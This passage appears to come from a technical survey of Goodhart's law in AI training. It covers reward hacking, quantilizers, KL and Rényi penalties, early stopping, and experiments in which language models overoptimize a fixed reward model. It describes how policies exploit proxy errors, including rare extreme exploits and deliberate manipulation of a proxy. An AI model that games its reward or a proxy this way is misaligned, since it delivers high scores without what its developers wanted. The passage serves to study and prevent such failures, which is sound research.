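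But the cells might be broad. If one of them contained every future in which the grid works and nobody gets hurt, a capable agent could often reach it. With an attainability of one half instead of one in a million, the bound in the example drops from 2.3 million bits to 4.7 bits. With a bound that low, the theorem gives no reason to think the objective is unsafe, but it doesn't show that the objective is safe either. The disagreement is then about how well a system extends what it has learned from examples to unfamiliar cases, as it was over Grace's comparison with faces. The paper leaves a fuller treatment of generalization to future work.

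### Why a limited agent can do better

Under the conditions of the theorem, only a competent agent can cause a catastrophe, since an agent that acts at random stays near the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result, Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some degree of restraint, gives a result better than the contemporary value. Their proof uses a penalty to keep the agent close to the best uninformed policies, and also requires that some of these policies would turn out better than others.

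The proof starts with a proxy made of a little of the designer's true objective and a lot of random noise. An agent that maximized this proxy would mostly pursue the noise. If an agent leans only slightly towards policies with higher scores, the noise pushes it in random directions, which cancel out on average. The small true component always pushes it the same way, so the average result improves.

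The improvement can be tiny. Suppose the agent starts out equally likely to choose either of two policies, whose true values are 0.4 and 0.6, and the proxy contains a tenth of the true objective. The variance of the true values is 0.01, so the average true value initially rises by 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 per unit of optimization pressure. The theorem shows that some level of pressure helps, but not that anyone can find it or that the gain is worth having. Still, a poor proxy that could lead an unlimited agent to catastrophe can improve the results of a limited one.

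### Proxies that can never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask whether a proxy could be safe however an agent optimized it. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true objective. Suppose a person wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values each equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but becomes hackable if the robot can clean each room with any probability. Cleaning the attic 60% of the time and nothing else then scores 0.6 and is worth 0.6 to the person, while always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time scores 0.5 but is worth 1.5. Skalse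 and colleagues prove more generally that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true objective does or ranks them all equal. With a finite list of policies, other unhackable proxies exist, except in a special case that a later paper identified.

That paper, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), extends the result to prediction errors in agents like Turner's planner, which scores plans by the diamonds it expects them to produce. Even if the agent's objective is perfect, any error in its world model that affects the ranking of policies will make it rank some pair of them backwards, again if small variations are available. The paper also gives a condition under which these reversals must stay small. Suppose each step earns between 0 and 1, and we tolerate a reversal if either the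 true or the predicted difference in value between the two policies is at most 1. If the model misplaces at most a fraction d of the probability at each step, no larger reversal can occur as long as the agent looks no more than about 1 + 1/√d steps ahead. With errors of 1%, that is 11 steps. To have the same guarantee 101 steps ahead, the agent would need errors of no more than 0.01%.

An agent may never come across a reversal that exists among the possible policies, and Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition may be too strict. A proxy for washing dishes that gives no credit for solving climate change counts as hackable, but no dishwashing robot will go wrong as a result. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a looser definition, under which reward hacking occurs only if optimizing the proxy leads to a worse result than some base policy, such as typical human driving. This resembles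 Neth's Actual Balance, which also compares the result with a starting point.

Sometimes a small error does ruin the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which the proxy matches the true reward, except that it also gives a small reward for a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1,000 and is followed by about 10,000 steps with no reward, so the average is about 0.1 per step. If the proxy gives 50 for every step spent in the intermediate state, an agent that maximizes its average proxy reward will stay there and never reach the goal.

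### Which premise a contextual agent would have to break

An agent has to keep the world from settling where the proxy is highest to escape the theorem of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. Valuing the neglected feature may not be enough. Suppose an agent in Neth's world starts at the best state, where happiness and beauty each use 10 of the 20 units of budget. In each situation, either its liking for happiness is active and it moves 0.1 units from beauty to happiness, or its liking for beauty is active and it moves 0.1 units back. If 60% of situations activate the liking for happiness, beauty loses 0.02 units per decision on average and is close to its minimum after about 450 decisions. This agent values beauty and doesn't maximize anything, but it brings the world close to the state a maximizer of happiness would have reached.

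The drift would stop if the agent's liking for beauty grew stronger as beauty became scarce, as hunger grows when a person has not eaten. Similarly, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the world approaches its best state if a person supervising the robot keeps replacing the proxy so that it covers the features where a little more budget would currently do the most and the least good, and if the robot leaves all other features unchanged. Neth objects that this requires measuring every feature, when people use proxies because they can't. An agent with contextual values has the same problem, because its values can't respond to a shortage it doesn't notice.

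If the agent were generally reluctant to disturb things, that would also make a premise false, even if it had no particular liking for beauty. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot leaves unchanged every feature the proxy doesn't mention, a suitably chosen proxy rises only when true value does. But the agent would have to be reluctant in every situation where it could do lasting damage.

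The theorem of Marklund and colleagues is easier to escape, because it concerns an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy that scores highest on a fixed objective over outcomes. An agent could differ from this by considering only a few ordinary plans, by caring about how it acts as well as what results, or by continuing to revise its aims as it learns what people want. Shard theorists say people do all three. Marklund and colleagues observe that today's systems typically stop learning before deployment and are then "not explicitly optimizing a consequentialist objective". They add that such a system might still behave as if it were, and call for research on when such systems are safe.

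Contextual values affect Skalse and colleagues' result the least, because it concerns pairs of objectives and a set of policies rather than any particular agent. A hackable proxy is hackable whichever agent uses it. An agent still avoids the harm if it would never adopt the policies that the proxy ranks wrongly, or if it doesn't move towards higher proxy scores.

That last escape may not be available during training. Even if a trained network maximizes nothing, the algorithm that trains it pushes a proxy upwards, and Skalse and colleagues count any search that tends towards higher proxy scores as optimization. A developer who trained a network on an incomplete reward until the reward could rise no further would be running the process in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, with the network's behaviour in place of the world. But developers usually stop earlier, or penalize the network for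 moving too far from where it began.

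## Theorems on agents that optimize only part of the way

Stopping early and penalizing distance are both kinds of mild optimization, meaning schemes that make an agent optimize less than fully. Marklund and colleagues proved with Goldilocks' Law that there is some amount of restraint at which optimizing even a poor proxy does a little good, but the law doesn't specify that amount. Theorems about particular schemes come closer to specifying it. Some put limits on how much harm an agent can do, and others concern whether it achieves what people wanted. A scheme that does well at preventing harm can do badly at achieving what people wanted, and vice versa.

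### Satisficers and quantilizers

A satisficer, like the one in Arbital's cauldron example, guarantees a good enough score and nothing else. Suppose a job can be done in 1,000 equally ordinary ways. Ten of them score high enough, and one of those ten is a disaster. A satisficer that picks at random among the ten causes the disaster one time in ten. If it instead takes the first good enough plan it finds, and its search always reaches the disastrous one first, it causes the disaster every time.

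Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed the quantilizer, an agent whose decision rule includes a random choice. It has a base policy, such as the actions a person might take weighted by how likely the person is to take them. It ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 1 it imitates the base policy, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions the base policy might take. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, gives the example of an AI system meant to cure cancer that could lower the cancer rate by giving people another terminal illness. If the base policy almost never does this, a quantilizer will seldom do it either, however high the action's expected utility.

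The guarantee takes only a few lines to derive. Let b(a) be the probability that the base policy takes action a, and let c(a) be the harm the action does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer puts all its probability on a set of actions that the base policy takes with total probability q. Each action in the set therefore becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and every other action gets probability zero. So no action has a probability above b(a)/q. Multiplying by the harm and adding up over all actions gives

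expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the base policy.

With q = 0.01, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base policy. If the base policy takes a disastrous action once in a million decisions, the quantilizer takes it at most once in ten thousand, while a maximizer would take it every time if that action scored highest. Because the derivation doesn't use the utility function, the bound holds however wrong that function is, and nobody has to know beforehand which actions are harmful.

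Choosing the best-looking of n samples from the base policy has the same kind of bound on expected harm, since an action is at most n times as likely to appear among n samples as in one. With 100 samples, expected harm is at most 100 times that of a single sample.

Taylor also proved that no other policy with this guarantee has a higher expected utility. A policy that made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does would break the bound if that action caused all the harm. With every action's probability capped this way, an agent gets the highest expected utility by raising the top-ranked actions to the cap, which is what a quantilizer does. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that giving a maximizer a bonus for resembling the base policy isn't enough, because the agent still tends to settle on one action, and that action may cause unlimited hidden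 harm.

### When the bound is useless

The bound is useless unless the base policy is already safe. If one in 50 of its actions is a disaster, multiplying by 100 gives an upper bound of 2 on the probability of disaster, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1.

The bound can also be too weak to justify a small q. Suppose the true value of an action is its utility score minus some hidden harm, and the base policy's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, with an average hidden harm of 1. A quantilizer then has an average score of 100 − 50q and an expected harm of at most 1/q. Imitating the base policy (q = 1) gives an average true value of 49. With q = 0.14, the guaranteed average is about 86, close to the best possible guarantee. But with q = 0.01, the average score is 99.5 and the harm could average 100, so the guaranteed average is −0.5. If the base policy's hidden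 harm averaged 50, no quantilizer would have a better guarantee than imitation. A designer needs to know roughly how much harm the base policy does to choose q well, although the bound holds without that knowledge.

In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor connects this trade-off with Goodhart's law. Taylor considers an estimate of value that is not much too high on average under the base policy, but where an adversary decides which actions get the errors. The adversary would put an enormous error on an action so rare that it hardly affects the average, and a maximizer would choose that action. Under this kind of condition, the most cautious choice is a quantilizer, or no action if even the quantilizer's worst case is bad.

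A quantilizer can also lose hidden benefits. Ordinary actions may have large unforeseen consequences, good and bad, that roughly cancel out. If the base policy's hidden harms and hidden benefits each average 10, the net effect is zero, but a 0.01-quantilizer could do harm averaging 1,000 and lose all the benefits. Carey concludes that when hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee, and thinks that assumption is the right one for fully general, autonomous tasks. Carey considered it an open question whether any important narrower task suits a quantilizer.

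The bound also weakens when an agent quantilizes many decisions separately. Suppose a base policy answers 30 yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. An agent that quantilizes each answer with q = 0.5 always gives the higher-ranked one, so no single answer becomes more than twice as likely. But the base policy produces any particular series of 30 answers about once in a billion attempts, while this agent produces the same series every time. If the harm depends on the whole series, the agent could do about a billion times as much harm as the base policy. Quantilizing over whole plans restores the bound of 1/q, but it gives the agent much less freedom, because picking from the top 1% of plans amounts to fewer than seven yes-or-no choices, however long the plan is. Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions in a world with finitely many states,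 where an agent can compute such a policy efficiently.

### A KL penalty applied to three answers

Developers of language models more often use the KL penalty. The policy that maximizes the average proxy minus 1/λ times the KL divergence from the base policy gives each answer a probability proportional to

base probability × exp(λ × proxy).

At λ = 0 this policy is the base policy, and as λ grows it approaches a maximizer. No other policy with the same KL divergence from the base policy has a higher average proxy score, but nothing about true quality follows from this alone.

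*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with three possible answers to a question. The base policy gives the first two with probability 0.49 each and the third with probability 0.02. Their true qualities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy puts 60% of its weight on quality and 40% on a spurious score that is highest for the worst answer, so the proxy values are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. The proxy looks excellent at first because its correlation with quality under the base policy is 0.88.

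| λ | Average proxy | Average quality | Chance of the worst answer | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.552 | 0.743 | 2% | 0 |
| 10 | 0.594 | 0.824 | 4% | 0.20 |
| 29 | 0.619 | 0.862 | 7% | 0.60 |
| 50 | 0.622 | 0.850 | 10% | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.625 | 0.784 | 23% | 0.91 |
| 200 | 0.634 | 0.555 | 69% | 2.30 |

At first, optimization mostly moves probability from the mediocre answer to the good one, because their proxy values differ by 0.14. Once the mediocre answer has almost no probability left, the only remaining way to raise the proxy is to move probability from the good answer to the worst one, whose proxy value is 0.02 higher. Quality peaks near λ = 29 and falls below that of the base policy at about λ = 121. Between λ = 29 and λ = 200, the proxy rises by only 0.015, but quality falls by 0.31.

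A quantilizer behaves similarly. With q = 0.5 it gives the good answer 96% of the time, for an average quality of 0.88, which is higher than the KL-regularized policy reaches at any strength in this example. With q = 0.02 or less it always gives the worst answer. Both methods work at the right strength, but neither includes a way to determine it.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The errors in this example are small. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty can also control errors of unlimited size. They write the proxy as the true value plus an error. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x, and light-tailed otherwise.

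They prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the base policy, then for any proxy score and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches that score within that limit. Such a policy can be built by making outcomes above a high threshold slightly more common. The table applies this construction to an error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³. The KL divergence comes from the two-outcome formula. The last column assumes that true value is normally distributed under the base policy with a standard deviation of 1, so a divergence of D can change its average by at most √(2D).

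| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, base policy | Chance, new policy | Increase in average proxy | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible change in average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^−9 | 1 in 100 | over 10 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| 1 million | 10^−18 | 1 in 10,000 | over 100 | 0.003 | 0.08 |
| 1 billion | 10^−27 | 1 in a million | over 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |

The proxy rises while the KL divergence falls towards zero. The divergence is the extreme outcome's new probability multiplied by the logarithm of how many times more likely it has become. From one row to the next, the outcome becomes a thousand times more extreme and the policy produces it a hundredth as often, but the logarithm grows by only about 16. If the error were normally distributed, the logarithm would grow with the square of the threshold, and raising the average error by 10 standard deviations would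 require a KL divergence of at least 50 nats.

Kwa and colleagues call this result catastrophic Goodhart, although the policy behaves almost exactly like the base policy and is about as good. The failure is that its proxy score can rise without limit and bring no improvement in what people wanted.

The result reverses when errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. If the true value also has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that loosening the KL penalty raises the average true value without limit. They prove a similar pair of results for an agent that accepts any outcome whose proxy exceeds a threshold, which is how a satisficer behaves if it picks at random among acceptable options. Suppose the threshold is 100 and the true value is normal with a standard deviation of 1. If the error is also normal with the same standard deviation, a total of 100 most likely comes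 from about 50 of each. If the error has the 1/x³ tail, it supplies nearly all of the 100, and the accepted outcomes have an average true value of about 0.03, so a satisficer with a high threshold can be harmless but achieve almost nothing.

Independence is a strong assumption, and weaker ones that sound sufficient can fail. In a counterexample from the same paper, the true value is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when the true value lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The proxy is right on average at every level of true value, and the errors are light-tailed. But very high proxy scores nearly always come from the region where errors occur, so the average true value approaches 1 as the threshold rises, instead of growing without limit. The paper gives this limit as 0, but it is 1 because a slightly smaller error is enough to reach the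 threshold when the true value is near the top of the region. In the three-answer example, the errors also depend on quality but are bounded, and quality falls.

These theorems show that certain policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a penalty would more likely increase both the proxy and the KL divergence, and possibly true value too. They are less hopeful about training that holds the divergence at a fixed level, because a policy could then use all the permitted divergence on rare, increasingly extreme exploits while the quality of its other answers falls back.

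To see whether real reward models give light-tailed or heavy-tailed scores, they tested two open ones, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) and 16,000 sequences written by a chat model. The scores looked light-tailed, apart from one ambiguous result for the larger model on random text. They also searched for sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best one found 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, which is very little for moving that far. But there are more than 10^2000 possible sequences, so a limited search cannot exclude others that the model overrates much more. Light-tailed rewards are also only indirect evidence about the errors.

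A developer could also cap the reward, since a bounded error can't be heavy-tailed. This is safe when very high scores are meaningless. But for a system that trades shares, rare large gains and losses matter, and capped rewards would give it no incentive to account for their size.

### Penalties that weigh rare behaviour more heavily

A KL penalty tolerates rare exploits because it averages the logarithm of the change in probability. The Rényi divergences are a family of measures, numbered by their order, in which higher orders give more weight to the largest changes. Order 1 is the KL divergence. Order 2 is the logarithm of 1 + χ², where χ² ("chi-squared") is the sum of (new probability)²/(base probability) over all behaviours, minus 1. Infinite order is the logarithm of the largest factor by which anything has become more likely. A 0.01-quantilizer is at a distance of ln 100, or about 4.6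 nats, by all of these measures. But other policies within the same limit can behave very differently. Take an action that the base policy performs once in a million decisions:

| Limit of 4.6 nats on the divergence of | Highest probability the action can reach |
|---|---|
| Order 1 (KL) | 38% |
| Order 2 (χ² of at most 99) | 1% |
| Infinite order (nothing over 100 times as likely) | 0.01% |

The policies that exploited the heavy-tailed error with little divergence by the earlier measure have large χ² divergences, about 10^5, 10^10 and 10^15 for the three thresholds.

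*Correlated Proxies* has a guarantee of this kind that concerns true reward. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy, and measure all gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then, for any positive r,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

The first term inside the brackets increases with the proxy, and the second subtracts a penalty that grows with the distance from the base policy and shrinks as the correlation improves. In Gans's example, the theorem guarantees a quality of at least 0.83 at λ = 29, where the true quality is 0.86, and at least 0.782 at λ = 100, where the true quality is 0.784. At λ = 200 the guarantee drops to 0.54, below the base policy's 0.74, so a designer who calculated it would know not to go that far. To calculate it, the designer would need to estimate r by judging the true quality of some of the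 base policy's behaviour. The theorem also doesn't show that the guaranteed gain can ever be positive.

In their theorem, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan also change the penalty so that it compares how often two policies reach each combination of state and action. Developers usually compare the actions two policies take in the same situation, but small changes in action can add up to a very different situation, as when a simulated diabetes patient gets slightly too little insulin at every step. The two comparisons are the same for a chatbot that answers a single question, but they differ for an agent that takes many steps.

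Their experiments include three simulations in which an unrestrained policy did much worse than the base policy. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. Less negative is better.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
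| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −11.2 | −2.7 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Both penalties prevented the collapse. With the χ² penalty, the traffic and glucose policies achieved about 85% of the improvement that training on the true reward achieved, but the pandemic policy achieved only 11%. Its proxy leaves out the political harm that restrictions cause, and staying close to the base policy does not supply that information. These results are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that worked best, which someone who couldn't measure true reward would have had to guess.

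Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend the case for higher-order penalties by studying errors whose chance of exceeding x shrinks like exp(−x^θ), where θ = 2 resembles a normal distribution and any θ below 1 is heavy-tailed. They prove that a limit on Rényi divergence keeps the proxy reward finite for these errors, whereas a limit on KL divergence may not. They also show that the highest of n scores grows at most like (ln n)^(1/θ). With a thousand samples, that factor is 2.6 for θ = 2 and 48 for θ = 0.5. A finite proxy reward rules out the unlimited exploits that Kwa and colleagues describe, but does not guarantee that true value will rise. In experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and deliberate attacks on a reward model, Zhang and colleagues found that higher-order penalties kept the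 proxy more in line with a better measure of quality than a KL penalty did.

### When to stop training

A developer can also keep the same objective and stop the optimization early. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derive a stopping rule from geometry. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. The possible policies then form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the direction of the proxy until it reaches a face, and then along that face. If the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, both rise until the policy reaches the first face. After that, the proxy still rises, but the true reward may fall.

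Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ (an angle here, not the tail parameter). When the path runs at an angle φ to the proxy's direction, the proxy rises at cos φ times its full rate. The true reward could point up to θ further away from the path, so it is certain to rise only while φ + θ is below 90 degrees, which means while cos φ is greater than sin θ. The rule is therefore to stop once the proxy's rate of gain falls below sin θ times its full rate. If θ is 30 degrees, training stops when the rate drops below half its full value. Training could continue with the path at 50 degrees from the proxy, where the rate is 64% of full, but should stop at 70 degrees, where it is 34%.

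The rule guarantees that the true reward never falls on the way, and in tests on small simulated worlds it prevented every drop. On average, it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the kind of world. In about four fifths of the runs, full optimization would not have caused a drop. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend early stopping for cases where avoiding a drop is essential. Training stops sooner than necessary if the designer overestimates the angle, but if the designer underestimates it, the rule may in the worst case give no protection.

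### What a contextual agent has in common with these schemes

All of these agents have an objective. A KL-regularized policy maximizes the proxy minus a penalty. A commenter on *Infrafunctions and robust optimization* explained that a quantilizer can also count as a maximizer, if its objective is the worst-case result over many possible utility functions. Any single action then scores badly, because one of those functions might give it a very low value, while a random choice among many actions averages out these low values. The guarantees therefore come mostly from a limit on how far the agent's behaviour can depart from a base policy known to be tolerable, and not from the absence of maximization.

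An agent with contextual values might have such a limit. Suppose its active values simply add to the logits of its next thought, as Turner's candy rules do. The probability of each thought is then proportional to its usual probability times the exponential of the values' total influence on it, which is the form of a KL-regularized policy. If that total always stays between −2.3 and 2.3, no thought can become more than e^4.6, or about 100, times as likely as it would be without those values. For a single thought, this agent satisfies the same harm bound as a 0.01-quantilizer, without any utility function. The bound is even tighter for the man who thinks of five things to do with his brother and picks the most appealing, because he is at most five times as likely to choose a disastrous idea as he would be if he thought of only one.

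But plans consist of many thoughts, and a limit of 100 on each thought becomes a limit of 10^20 on a sequence of ten, which offers no protection. Turner's step-by-step planner has the same weakness. A proof would have to limit the change in whole plans, perhaps by showing that the agent's values counteract drift as it builds up. It would also have to specify the base policy. A person has no obvious base policy, since habits and values develop together and keep changing. For a language model, the network before reinforcement learning is a natural choice, and developers can measure how far training has moved it. But any bound derived from that distance applies equally to a network with contextual values and to one that seeks reward, so contextual values would matter to the proof only if they kept the distance small.

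Proving that the agent also achieves what people want would require something like the correlation in Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's theorem. A correlation averaged over all situations would not be enough, because an agent's values could match people's wishes closely in ordinary work and be unrelated to them in the few situations where it designs other minds. The theorem requires a positive correlation, so it would give no guarantee in those situations unless the agent stayed with the base policy.

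## Experiments that raise optimization pressure step by step

Researchers have to measure how hard a developer can optimize against a particular reward model before the answers get worse, because it can't be derived from a theorem alone. They have done so by keeping the reward model, which is the proxy, fixed and raising the optimization pressure in steps. Past some point, the proxy score keeps rising while true performance falls, which they call overoptimization.

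### A large reward model in place of people

These experiments require a true score for a huge number of answers, and paying people to judge them all would cost too much. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers to everyday instructions, always marking the higher-scoring answer as better. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold scores. Gold scores are in standard deviations, with the language model's average before optimization set to 0.

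They applied pressure in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, which involves no training. The language model writes n answers to a question, and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of this procedure from the original model depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

To see why, suppose an answer scores higher on the proxy than a fraction u of the model's answers. Best-of-n returns it only if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, so best-of-n is n × u^(n−1) times as likely to return it as a single draw is. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the winning answers. Since ln u averages −1/n over those answers, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. That is 1.4 nats for 10 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10.0 for 60,000. Each tenfold increase in n adds only about 2.3 nats, so best-of-n needs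 very many samples to move far from the original model.

The appendix follows one question through the procedure: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, "A sponge" had the highest proxy score, and its gold score was 0.48. Out of 100, and again out of 1,000, the top answer was a remark about tornadoes, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores for a single question fluctuate like this, and the trend appears only in averages over many questions. The gold model also scored the pothole sentence above "A sponge", so the gold score, which stands in for the truth here, does not always match what a person would call the right answer.

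### Where the two curves peak

On average, the gold score rose, levelled off and then fell as the proxy score went on rising. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that two simple formulas fitted the gold score:

- Best-of-n: gold = d × (α − β × d)
- Reinforcement learning: gold = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α describes the initial gain and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both constants depend on the method and the proxy. The gold score peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), with a height of α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a height of βe^(α/β − 1).

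Suppose, with invented numbers, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The gain then peaks at 1 standard deviation, at 4 nats, or about 147 answers. It falls to 0.95 with 1,000 answers and to 0.66 with 60,000, about 400 times the number at the peak. It reaches zero at about 24 million answers.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. They trust the reinforcement learning formula less near the start, where its slope is infinite. Both formulas fall without limit at large distances, but the experiments did not go nearly far enough to confirm that.

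Regressional Goodhart with independent, normally distributed errors would only slow the rise of the gold score, not reverse it. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, in which optimization produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy also gives high scores to answers that are far too long. They thought their models were too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that the trends might not hold once models could manipulate a proxy deliberately.

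### What moves the peak

Larger proxies withstood optimization better. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy size, while β fell as the proxy grew. Small changes in β shift the peak considerably because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. With α at 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from 7.4 to 20 nats and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79 standard deviations.

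More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons improved it substantially.

The larger of the two language models that Gao and colleagues tested exploited the proxy about as much as the smaller one. The gold score of the model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence as that of the model with 1.2 billion, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same. The larger model started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimization. According to Arbital's account of Goodhart's Curse, a more capable agent should find more of a proxy's flaws. The results are only mild evidence against a simple link between capability and exploitation, because both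 models were small by current standards and no other sizes were tried.

Their most surprising result was that adding a KL penalty, which the main reinforcement learning runs lacked, did not improve the policy's gold score at any given distance from the original model. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance and made the policy stop moving sooner. It therefore worked like early stopping, though they caution that this may depend on the training settings. The result is compatible with the simulations of Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, in which a KL penalty prevented a collapse, because stopping early enough would also prevent one.

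KL divergence was also a poor measure for comparing methods. Reinforcement learning produced much more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same effect. The two methods' curves looked more alike when plotted against the proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

Replacing the proxy during training might help more than a penalty. Suppose a developer divides training into k equal stages and trains a new proxy on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher than with a single proxy by β × d × ln k. In the example with α at 1 and β at 0.5, four stages would raise the gold score at the old peak from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues derived this result from their formula and did not test it. It must fail for large k, since otherwise the gain would have no limit. The developer resembles the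 person in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem who keeps replacing the robot's proxy.

Other researchers have found the same hump in a different family of models. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) used a proxy with 1.3 billion parameters and a gold model with 6.7 billion.

### The same hump without a separate reward model

Some training methods do not use a reward model. The best policy under a KL penalty reweights each answer by an exponential of its score, so the logarithm of how much more likely an answer has become during training can serve as an implicit score. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of answers to make this score higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Two related methods, IPO and SLiC, penalize mistakes differently.

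Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used all three methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried seven penalty strengths and had GPT-4 compare the results with the summaries in the dataset. With every method, the model's win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak penalties, models often did best after a quarter of one pass through the data and then got worse.

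Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. But a quadratic curve in the square root of the KL divergence, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a rise followed by a fall than for any exact formula.

This time, model size affected overoptimization. The smallest model overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest, trained with IPO, hardly did so at all. This need not contradict the earlier result, because in these methods the language model also supplies the implicit score. A larger model is therefore also a larger proxy, and larger proxies had been less prone to overoptimization before.

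Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the comparisons determine about the probabilities of answers. For example, three possible answers might start out equally likely. One person prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody has judged the third. DPO's training objective is satisfied as long as the first two answers are equally likely, whether they have a probability of 50% each or 1% each, with 98% left for the unjudged answer. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the training data. Training never scores a new answer, so no part of this process searches for answers that would fool a grader.

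### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias have since proposed one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (2026). If developers train the proxy on M comparisons and allow the policy a KL divergence of K nats, the attainable gain grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of ln M and K.

The formula comes from a model in which possible answers have independent, normally distributed gold scores with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of them are relevant to any given question. They prove that

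gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Two separate limits produce this bound. First, a policy K nats away from the original can raise a normally distributed score by at most σ√(2K) on average. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The comparisons provide no information about the other answers, so the policy can at most pick the highest-scoring of those 2pM. With normally distributed scores, that answer averages at most √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above the mean.

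If σ and p are both 1, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000, a factor of 500, raises the ceiling by only 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2. A developer needs a budget of at least 7.1 nats to reach the lower ceiling and 13.3 nats to reach the higher one. A smaller budget wastes some of the data, and a larger one cannot raise the ceiling and may lead to overoptimization.

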